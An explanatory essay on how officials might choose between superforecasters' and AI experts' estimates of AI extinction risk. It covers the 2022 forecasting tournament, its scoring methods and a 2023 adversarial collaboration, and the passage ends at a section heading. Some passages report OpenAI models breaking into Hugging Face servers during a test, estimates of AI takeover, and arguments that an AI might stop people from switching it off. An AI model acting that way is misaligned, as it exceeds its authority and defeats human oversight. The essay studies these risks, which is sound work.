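# Superforecaster and expert estimates of AI extinction risk: which should an official body use?

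## Who superforecasters and domain experts are, and why officials want their estimates

A superforecaster is a generalist who ranked among the most accurate participants in past forecasting tournaments, whose questions mostly resolve within about two years. A domain expert has specialist knowledge of the risk in question, here AI. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, asked both groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster answered 0.38%, and the median AI expert answered 3%, about eight times as much.

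An official drafting a national risk register, or a summary of the science for a treaty conference, has to choose whether to adopt one group's figure, print both, combine them into one, or give no figure. Both groups are hard to dismiss because the superforecasters have the better record of predicting world events in general, while the experts know more about the technology.

### The public estimates of September 2026

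Few people outside the field followed this disagreement until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic. Coxon, who had spent about three years in AI research there and at OpenAI, wrote on X that developers themselves "earnestly believe" their work may wipe out humanity before the decade ends. The post passed 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly backed Coxon in a post that *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reprints. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Neel Nanda, a research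 scientist at Google DeepMind, also put the chance of extinction at at least 10% and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Officials reacted to the warning within days, but they disagreed. A senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". President Trump told reporters on 10 September that he had no concerns about extinction and worried about losing the AI race to China, while the European Commission called for global rules (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that weekend that the industry should slow down, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

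Other critics accepted that AI is dangerous but objected to putting a number on the risk. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence, and that neither exists here. Epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, largely agrees about the evidence but gives numbers anyway. He told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and also that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford (2026) sets the two remarks side by side in *The problem with P(doom)*. Gold aimed the objection at employees of AI companies, but it also applies to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%,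 which is given to two decimal places although it has no observed AI-caused extinctions to support it either.

### Catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

Public estimates are hard to compare because people attach them to different events. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains that insiders use "p(doom)" as shorthand for the probability of disaster from AI, but some people mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Sources differ even on what Amodei's estimate refers to. Scribner describes it as a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives it as a 25% chance of human extinction.

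The 2022 tournament used stricter definitions. Extinction meant that humanity dies out or the world population falls below 5,000, and catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity, about 820 million people today, dies within five years. A sudden extinction is also a catastrophe, so a person's estimate for catastrophe should never be lower than their estimate for sudden extinction, and it is often several times higher. An official who reports a catastrophe figure as the risk of extinction therefore overstates that risk, perhaps badly.

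Loss of control fits neither definition, since people could lose power over their future and go on living. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, put the chance of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His figure is not an estimate of extinction risk. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what outcomes could be similarly bad. A forecaster cannot estimate the probability of what Marks describes until someone specifies those outcomes.

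The period an estimate covers matters as much as the definitions. Hubinger's 10% covers ten years, while the tournament experts' 3% covers about 78. If the risk were spread evenly over each period, Hubinger's estimate would imply roughly 1% a year and the tournament experts' about 0.04%. Hubinger's annual figure would be more than twenty-five times theirs, though a newspaper would describe him and the tournament experts in the same words.

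### Where superforecasters come from

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing expert judgment in the 1980s. Over about two decades he collected more than 82,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The average expert did little better than chance and did worse than crude statistical rules that extended recent trends. Accuracy depended more on how experts thought than on their credentials or years of experience. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily did better than those who fitted events into one big theory, and the second group did worst on long-range questions inside their own specialty. Accuracy fell toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

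In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, turned this work into a four-year contest. It paid five university-based teams to forecast the answers to several hundred questions, such as whether a government would fall or a country would test a weapon before a set date. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. By Tetlock's account in *Superforecasting* (2015), the project beat the agency's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which the agency dropped the other teams.

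The project named the top 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters" at the end of each year and had them work together. If their success had been luck, they should have slipped back toward the average the next year, but about 70% kept their standing from one year to the next. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than ordinary volunteers were about events 100 days away. The best-known claim about them, that they outdid intelligence analysts with access to secret material by about 30%, is less well supported than its fame suggests. The columnist David Ignatius reported it in 2013 from an unnamed participant in the project, and the underlying comparison was classified.

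So the record is real, and it covers questions of a certain kind: short-range, clearly defined and about events that happen fairly often.

### How the Brier score works, and where it fails

Tournaments usually rank forecasters by the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. In its simplest form, the score for one question is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The organisers average this over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

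Suppose that forecaster A gives 80% to each of ten events and forecaster B gives 60%.

| | Score if an event happens | Score if it does not | Average if 8 of 10 happen | Average if 6 of 10 happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (80%) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| B (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Suppose forecaster A gives each of ten events an 80% chance and forecaster B gives each a 60% chance. A gets the better score if eight of the events happen, and B does if six happen. The score favors the forecaster whose probability matched the frequency, so a forecaster gains nothing on average by exaggerating or hedging. Luck can easily affect the result over ten questions, but differences over several hundred are hard to attribute to luck.

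Now suppose A gives 0.1% and B gives 1% to each of a hundred unrelated disasters. If none of them happens, A scores 0.000001 and B scores 0.0001. Although B's probabilities were ten times as high as A's, the gap between their scores is about 400 times smaller than in the first example. A third forecaster who answered zero every time would have beaten them both. The result would not be good evidence for A, because if each disaster had a 1% chance, there would still be a 37% chance that none of the hundred happened. If one did happen, B would be ahead by a similarly tiny margin. Under other rules, such as the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives a very low probability to something that then happens gets a much worse score, but these rules too are useful only if some of the events happen.

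A forecaster can therefore have an excellent Brier score on elections and ceasefires without anyone learning whether their 0.1% estimate should have been 1%. Extinction forecasts have the further problem that if extinction happened, nobody would be alive to score them.

Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that existing forecasting contests were badly suited to extinction risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and nobody is sure which short-run events are early signs of extinction. They wanted forecasters to practise on probabilities below 1%. They also proposed reciprocal scoring, paying forecasters for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers, so that feedback arrives in days. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard, though agreement among skilled forecasters is only a proxy for the truth.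 They left open the question of how best to mix generalists with specialists.

### What an AI expert knows

Experts at leading AI developers can know things that generalist forecasters learn months later, if at all. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. ABC News reports that one of them was a more capable model that OpenAI was still testing internally. Staff knew about this model and what it could do before any outside forecaster could take it into account. They also know which safety methods have failed. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is this kind of inside information, and it is arguably more useful to an official than the 10% estimate in the same post.

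This knowledge seems to help with forecasts of the technology itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes AI as an anomalous field in which methods that work well elsewhere keep producing forecasts that are too low.

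But anyone forecasting extinction has to predict more than AI capabilities. They also have to judge whether a very capable system would turn against people, whether governments and companies would notice and respond in time, and whether an attack could kill everyone, including people in remote places. These questions concern war, disease, infrastructure and politics. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies, accepts that their employees sincerely believe the warnings but sees little reason to think they have broad expertise outside their technical field. Even readers who find Marcus too dismissive of the danger can accept that a person may be excellent at training models and have no record, good or bad, of predicting how those models affect society. Tetlock's early experts also knew their subjects, but that knowledge did not make them good forecasters.

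### What officials would use the number for

A risk register is a ranked list of dangers that a government uses to decide what to prepare for. The 2023 edition of the UK's National Risk Register sorts accidents and natural hazards into five bands by their likelihood over five years. The lowest band is under 0.2%, and the second highest is 5% to 25%. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.02% in five years and the experts' 3% to just under 0.2%. Both fall in the lowest band, though the experts' figure barely does, so officials compiling a register hardly need to choose between them. Hubinger's estimate would fall three bands higher by the same method. But an even spread is a crude assumption, and Hubinger apparently does not share it. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*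 that Hubinger considers current risks low. For a register, an estimate that ends in 2030 would be far more useful than one that ends in 2100, and it would only have to be accurate enough to identify the right band.

Cost-benefit analysis instead needs the amount by which a policy would lower the risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if researchers could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million expected lives. The choice of group can greatly affect the result here. An imaginary policy that removes a tenth of the risk would save about 3 million expected lives on the superforecasters' figure and about 25 million on the experts'. At $13 million a life, roughly the value that US agencies use, the benefits are about $40 trillion and $320 trillion. Either would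 justify a testing programme that costs a few billion dollars. A slowdown that cost 1% of world output every year for fifty years would come to nearly $60 trillion before discounting, so only the experts' figure would justify it. The one-tenth reduction is invented, however, and neither group's headline estimate shows how much a real policy would lower the risk.

Negotiators have less use for precision. When the European Commission called for global rules, the United States and China were preparing for a summit, and the American president had just said he had no concerns about extinction. A delegation in that position can dismiss any single estimate as the opinion of one camp. A summary for such a meeting has to define the event and the date in terms that every side accepts, show how widely credible estimates range, and explain why they differ, since, as Karger and colleagues observe, bare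 probabilities persuade few people. It also has to separate the routes to disaster, which a single probability of extinction combines. Scribner distinguishes people turning powerful AI into a weapon from people losing control of it. A treaty against weaponization would restrict who can use a model, while one against loss of control would restrict what developers may build.

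## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the first attempt to get estimates of extinction risk from superforecasters and experts side by side, with exact definitions, fixed dates and written reasons. In the summer of 2021, Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for a grant to run it. The best-known estimates at the time were the philosopher Toby Ord's personal ones, published as a table in his book *The Precipice*. Most others came from quick conference surveys or from think-tank reports that defined disaster in incompatible ways. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said the organisers spent about six months on definitions, including about three pages on what counts as an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

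### Participants, stages and prizes

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar reverses these counts in one of a series of forum posts she wrote on the results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The same post lists answers from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

Only about 30 of the 80 experts specialised in AI. Around ten worked on nuclear risk, and the rest on biological threats, climate change or extinction risk in general. The organisers recruited them by writing to academic laboratories, companies and think tanks and by asking their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Karger calls the group "a convenience sample" and does not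 claim that it represents AI experts in general.

The participants went through four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, and everyone revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members argued and revised again.
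4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and revised a last time.

Participants did all of this in writing on an online platform. The tournament had 59 questions, according to the economist Matt Clancy in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Everyone had to answer the ones about catastrophe and extinction. Each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024. Karger estimated that the participants wrote more than five million words of explanation.

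The organisers paid for persuasion as well as accuracy. Team members voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. For short-range forecasts, the organisers set money aside to pay out in 2024 and 2030 under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. That approach does not work for questions about 2050 and 2100, because hardly anyone will think harder today for a small payment decades from now.

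### How reciprocal scoring works

For the distant questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, a method described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that cannot see each other's answers. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and the organiser pays them a prize that shrinks with the square of their distance from it. If the other group's median is 2%, someone who predicts 5% misses by three points and wins a ninth as much as someone who predicts 3% and misses by one.

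Rewarding forecasters for matching each other may not produce good forecasts, since they could all win by settling on the same lazy guess. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If they all give the same answer, whichever it is, none of them can gain by changing alone. Now suppose that Anna always does the serious modelling, that Bob and Charlie know somebody in the group does, and that everyone expects it to lead to the same answer. Then only 500 million can win, so Bob and Charlie have a reason to do the modelling too.

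Reciprocal scoring did well in a test on questions whose answers could be checked. The researchers randomly assigned about 1,500 members of the public to three conditions. A third gave forecasts without pay, a third earned money for being close to the truth, and a third earned money for predicting what a set of superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid one. This is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But the questions were short-range ones, on which superforecasters have a record of being right. A good guess at their median was therefore likely to be close to the truth, whereas nobody knows whether their median on extinction is accurate.

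Karger and colleagues also list ways in which reciprocal scoring can go wrong. Forecasters do best by copying the other group's bias if they think it is biased, and by leaving out anything they know that the other group does not. To address the problem of private knowledge, they propose large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This works for an obscure article in a foreign language, but much less well for what an employee of an AI company has seen at work and may not repeat. An expert who predicted the superforecasters' median would have had to set such knowledge aside. Some forecasters disliked the method from the start. Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, proposed three alternative scoring rules, partly out of frustration with existing ones, including reciprocal scoring.

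Each participant gave three answers to every long-range question: their own estimate, a prediction of the superforecasters' estimate and a prediction of the experts' estimate. Participants earned money only for the two predictions. The organisers' headline figures come mainly from the unpaid answers, so Hadshar's description of the forecasts as "incentivized" needs qualifying. Participants had no financial reason to give 0.38% rather than 3% as their own estimate, or the reverse. This removed any temptation to move their estimates toward the expected majority view, but it also meant that the prizes only indirectly rewarded careful thought about those estimates.

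### The estimates

Hadshar gives the median answers on AI. The extinction medians come from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, and the catastrophe medians come from 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| *Experts' estimate as a multiple of superforecasters'* | *200* | *37* | *8* |
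| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| *Experts' estimate as a multiple of superforecasters'* | *35* | *7* | *6* |

The familiar comparison is between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 and the experts' 3%. Measured as a ratio, this is the narrowest of the three gaps on extinction. For 2030, the superforecasters' median was one in a million and the experts' was one in 5,000. In percentage points, the gap is widest for 2100, at 2.6, compared with about 1.1 for 2050 and 0.02 for 2030. The ratio matters in a cost-benefit analysis, but a government that wanted to hold the risk of catastrophe below 5% would care about the level. It would have to cut the risk by more than half if it used the experts' figure of 12%, while the superforecasters' 2.13% is already below the limit.

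The groups also disagreed about the timing of the risk. Going by the medians, the superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of the extinction risk after 2050, and the experts a little under two-thirds. Both groups thought the risk in the early years was much lower than an even spread would imply. Spreading the superforecasters' 0.38% evenly from 2022 to 2100 puts about 0.04% in the years to 2030, roughly 400 times their forecast for 2030. The same calculation overstates the experts' 2030 forecast by a factor of about 15. A risk register should therefore use the 2030 forecasts instead of scaling down the ones for 2100.

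However, the ratio of 200 is less reliable than the ratio of eight. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between one in a million and one in 100,000, and someone who enters 0.0001% may only mean that the event is practically impossible. Members of the public gave far lower estimates when the organisers asked for odds and supplied examples of rare events. The expert median also came from only 29 answers, so a few different recruits could have changed it noticeably.

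Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives roughly the probability it assigned to a catastrophe going on to kill nearly everyone. The calculation is rough because the figures are medians and because a slow extinction might never meet the definition of a catastrophe. For 2100, the results are fairly close, at 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, so most of the disagreement about the century as a whole seems to be about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people at all. The results for 2050 differ much more, at 4% and 22%.

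Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. The geological and astronomical record supplies a base rate for these risks, and people who started from it reached the same estimate. For nuclear war, where the record is short, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was about 0.5% and the superforecasters' was 0.07%. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI, but thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

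### The arguments each side wrote down

Every team had to summarise its members' reasons, and the institute's analysts condensed these summaries further. Karger warns that the result is shaped by the researchers' own understanding of the debate.

Participants argued first about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. Those with low risk estimates expected the scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers add data and computing power, to stop holding before then, and pointed to a long history of failed predictions about AI. Those with high estimates replied that recent progress had been faster than forecast. Progress since 2022 has favoured the second view, but timing explains only part of the gap in the risk estimates. The median expert expected an AI system to meet a long list of advanced capabilities by 2046 and the median superforecaster by 2060,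 both well before 2100. When the organisers told superforecasters to assume such AI by 2070, their estimates of extinction risk more than quadrupled but stayed well below the experts'.

Much of the argument concerned how AI could kill everyone. Sceptics thought the logistics were close to impossible because people would defend themselves, AI would strengthen defences as well as attacks, and millions live in places so remote that an AI would gain little from the effort of hunting them down. The other side listed engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies not yet invented, and added that an AI might have to succeed only once. The point about remote populations is a good argument against extinction but a weak one against a catastrophe, which requires the death of one person in ten. The experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe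 by 2100 was still nearly six times the superforecasters'.

Participants also disagreed about why an AI would do such a thing. Some sceptics wrote that AI systems would bear no ill will, and that one that needed resources could look for them in space. The worried participants argued that even without ill will, a system pursuing almost any goal could have reason to prevent people from switching it off, or could use up resources that people need to live. Whether developers could prevent this depended on whether safety research could keep pace with AI development. Sceptics noted that the safety field was growing and that AI could help with the work, while their opponents thought the field was falling behind and that there might be only a few chances to get it right.

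The last large disagreement was about how people would respond to AI. Sceptics expected governments to regulate dangerous systems and operators to keep AI away from critical infrastructure, because the risk would be obvious. Others expected operators to hand over control because AI would do the job much more cheaply. Forecasts of economic growth suggest that this difference was deep. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this may reveal a main source of the gap in risk estimates, since both groups expected impressive machines but the superforecasters expected society to absorb them slowly and under control. If so, a good part of the disagreement is about institutions rather than computer science, and expertise in AI is less of an advantage in judging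 it.

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They may have seen AI as a cause of the other dangers, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build, or a general sense of how fragile the world is may have influenced all their answers. Karger thinks the tournament's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

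### How far the estimates moved

Participants first answered alone. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5%, and the AI experts' was 6%. Four months later the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The narrowing came entirely from the fall in the experts' median, since the superforecasters' median also fell slightly, which on its own would have widened the gap.

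The experts' median fell by half between their first and last forecasts, but Karger puts little weight on the change. It is statistically significant only if each forecast counts as independent, and forecasts from people who have argued in the same teams for months are hardly independent. News during those months may have reassured some experts. Many experts also left before the end, and Karger says that those who stayed did not change their minds much, so part of the fall could reflect who remained.

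Karger followed the discussions as they happened and saw some that were productive and others that were hopeless. In the productive ones, a participant pointed out a fact that another had overlooked, and the other revised the forecast. In the hopeless ones, an expert cited Ord's book as the basis for an estimate, a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and the two kept repeating themselves. The superforecaster's objection was fair, because an estimate borrowed from Ord adds no evidence to Ord's own. But the objection does not by itself justify a low estimate.

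### What the best reciprocal scorers believed

Reciprocal scoring also let the organisers rank people on questions that will not resolve for decades. Those who best predicted the two groups' answers gave lower estimates of risk themselves. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people), compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, which was less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts and lower than the median for all superforecasters.

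It would be a mistake, or at least premature, to treat reciprocal scores as a measure of accuracy and conclude that both headline figures are too high. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people, so their median of 0.24% is one person's answer. Hadshar also gives a mundane explanation for the superforecasters' higher scores. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers, and scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have known their colleagues' habits.

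A similar doubt applies to the ranking within each group. People tend to assume that others think much as they do. Someone who put the risk at 20% and leaned toward that figure when guessing others' estimates would miss both groups' medians by a wide margin, while someone at 0.5% who did the same would come close to the superforecasters' median. Low estimates would then go with high scores even if the true risk were 20%. Hadshar cites some evidence that people who score well on reciprocal questions also do well on short-range forecasts. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

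### Who took part, and who left

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited money and time, and many have concluded that preventing extinction, particularly by AI, is among the best ways to do it. A sample that draws heavily on them may well give higher estimates than a random sample of AI researchers would. The size of the difference is hard to judge because the 42% covers experts in every field, not only AI, and attending one meetup is a weak sign of commitment. Some people will have gone because they already feared AI, and others may have started to fear it there. Karger accepts the criticism and adds that the experts were probably younger than most readers would assume from the word "expert".

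Self-selection could have biased the sample in either direction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend months forecasting them, which would have lowered the expert median. Three superforecasters declined the invitation because they thought the experts were plainly wrong and the subject not worth their time. If many others felt the same and said nothing, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger is somewhat reassured that the experts' estimates roughly match those in earlier surveys, though those surveys also had selection problems.

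Experts were also much more likely than superforecasters to leave early. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Karger has not repeated those figures in public interviews, but he confirms that many more experts left and calls this a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds. He worries less about the final medians, because people had already given independent forecasts and he thinks those who left would probably not have moved much. That is plausible, but it is a guess about people who had left. The same reader suggested that an expert who gives up months for an unusual project is likely to be more open than most to unusual ideas, including AI extinction, whereas for a superforecaster a long tournament is a normal hobby.

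Participants who described the experience afterwards mostly complained about the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for comments and forgetting the details. The team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and many of the notes looked hastily written. Another participant, Damien Laird, could not remember ever having a good, mind-changing conversation in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls to understand why people disagreed. A third thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

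These are a few volunteers' recollections, and people who enjoyed the tournament may have had less reason to write. But Karger's account is broadly similar. He thought some exchanges were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. If he ran the tournament again, he would ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. He defends the tournament by saying that critics can claim of any study that its participants should have thought for longer, and that these participants engaged with the subject more than those in any earlier study of it.

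### Why the debate did not bring agreement

The organisers published their full results in *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), which said the most pressing practical question was why the experts' much higher estimates had moved the superforecasters so little. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), published in the International Journal of Forecasting, offered an explanation by contrasting two kinds of forecaster. An ideal Bayesian revises each probability by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, and two ideal Bayesians who share their evidence and trust each other should end up much closer together than these groups did. A more ordinary forecaster looks for evidence that confirms what they already think, and does so more freely when nobody will be able to show that they were wrong. Forecasters answering questions about 2100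 will never face that embarrassment, so months of discussion may only give each side better arguments for its original view.

Karger and colleagues support this with two findings about the participants most worried about AI. These participants made extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, where events would soon show whether they were right. They also expected other people's long-range estimates to be higher than they were.

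Both findings fit the explanation, but they also fit others. People who expect AI progress to accelerate would agree with everyone else about the next two years and disagree sharply about the next fifty, without deceiving themselves. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris much the same thing, that an exponential curve looks flat near its beginning. Someone can also overestimate other people's fears and still be right about AI. The mechanism also applies to both groups. A superforecaster who answers 0.38% for 2100 runs no more risk of embarrassment than an expert who answers 3% or 30%, and would be just as free to look only for reassuring evidence. The paper therefore gives a reason to doubt that more debate of the same kind would have brought the groups together, but no reason to prefer either estimate.

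The Unjournal (2024), which organises public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the 2023 working paper. It also had the AI model Claude compare that paper with the 2025 version. According to this comparison, *Deep Analysis*, the evaluation suggested sharing the data and raised the framing of the questions and the choice of experts as issues. Claude concluded that some changes in the 2025 version might reflect the evaluators' comments but that the authors had not followed several major suggestions, including one for more statistical inference. The comparison is labelled as unverified, and The Unjournal invited the authors to dispute it. The request for more statistical inference still seems reasonable, because a reader who sees 3% next to 0.38% cannot tell how much the 3% would shift with another 29 experts, and it could well shift a lot.

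### Where both groups would spend money

Before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide resources among the dangers. In separate questions, participants divided an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions in both surveys, except that the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second when dividing the $50 billion in the later survey.

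The superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI was low, but it was higher than their estimate for any other single cause. They also thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, which may be why they favored nuclear risk when dividing a whole budget. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded given what others were already spending, even if it should get less than nuclear risk overall.

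For an official with a fixed sum for preventing catastrophes, the choice between 0.38% and 3% may therefore matter little, since both groups would spend the next dollar on reducing AI risk. The surveys do not help an official decide how large that sum should be, or whether to slow AI development at great cost, because every question fixed the total and let respondents spend it only on reducing dangers. Karger suspects that the two groups would also agree on some policies, such as making AI developers legally liable for harm, but the tournament did not cover them.

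## The 2023 attempt to find what drives the disagreement

It was unclear after the tournament why four months of argument had changed participants' views so little. Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people to argue about AI alone for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the project an adversarial collaboration. In such a project, opponents must show that they can state each other's views fairly, and they try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds.

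### Two groups chosen because they disagreed

The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and their written reasons had impressed the researchers or other participants. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the institute expected each to give an estimate above 10%. To find them, it started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and then searched more widely.

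The gap between these groups therefore does not measure the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. The median AI expert in the tournament put the risk at 3% and would not have qualified for the concerned group. Several members of the concerned group also had strong forecasting records on short-range questions, so the groups did not divide neatly by profession.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The definition is somewhat broader than the tournament's definition of extinction.

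| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave a reason that had little to do with the project: after the release of GPT-4 that spring, governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. A fourth lowered theirs after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species was less bleak than they had thought.

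Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them. One started at one in 100 million, then said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change this forecast, almost certainly upward. The participant realised this meant the forecast was already too low, raised it tenfold, and later raised it tenfold again with, by their own account, very little logic. Estimates this small are evidently imprecise. The sceptics' highest final estimate was 20,000 times their lowest, a far larger ratio than that between the two groups' medians.

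### Whether they had understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues set out four possible explanations for the disagreement. The first, suggested by the critics, was that the two sides had not engaged properly. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics had extra reading, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, and each tried to summarise the other's position. Institute staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

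In a closing survey, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. Sceptics could explain why developers might cut corners on safety, and concerned participants could explain why killing everyone is hard. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people on each side thought the other had misunderstood them.

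The institute calls this evidence "moderate" in one part of its report and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can summarise an argument without seeing why someone else finds it compelling. Still, the project makes it unlikely that the disagreement comes from simple ignorance of the arguments.

### How to score a crux

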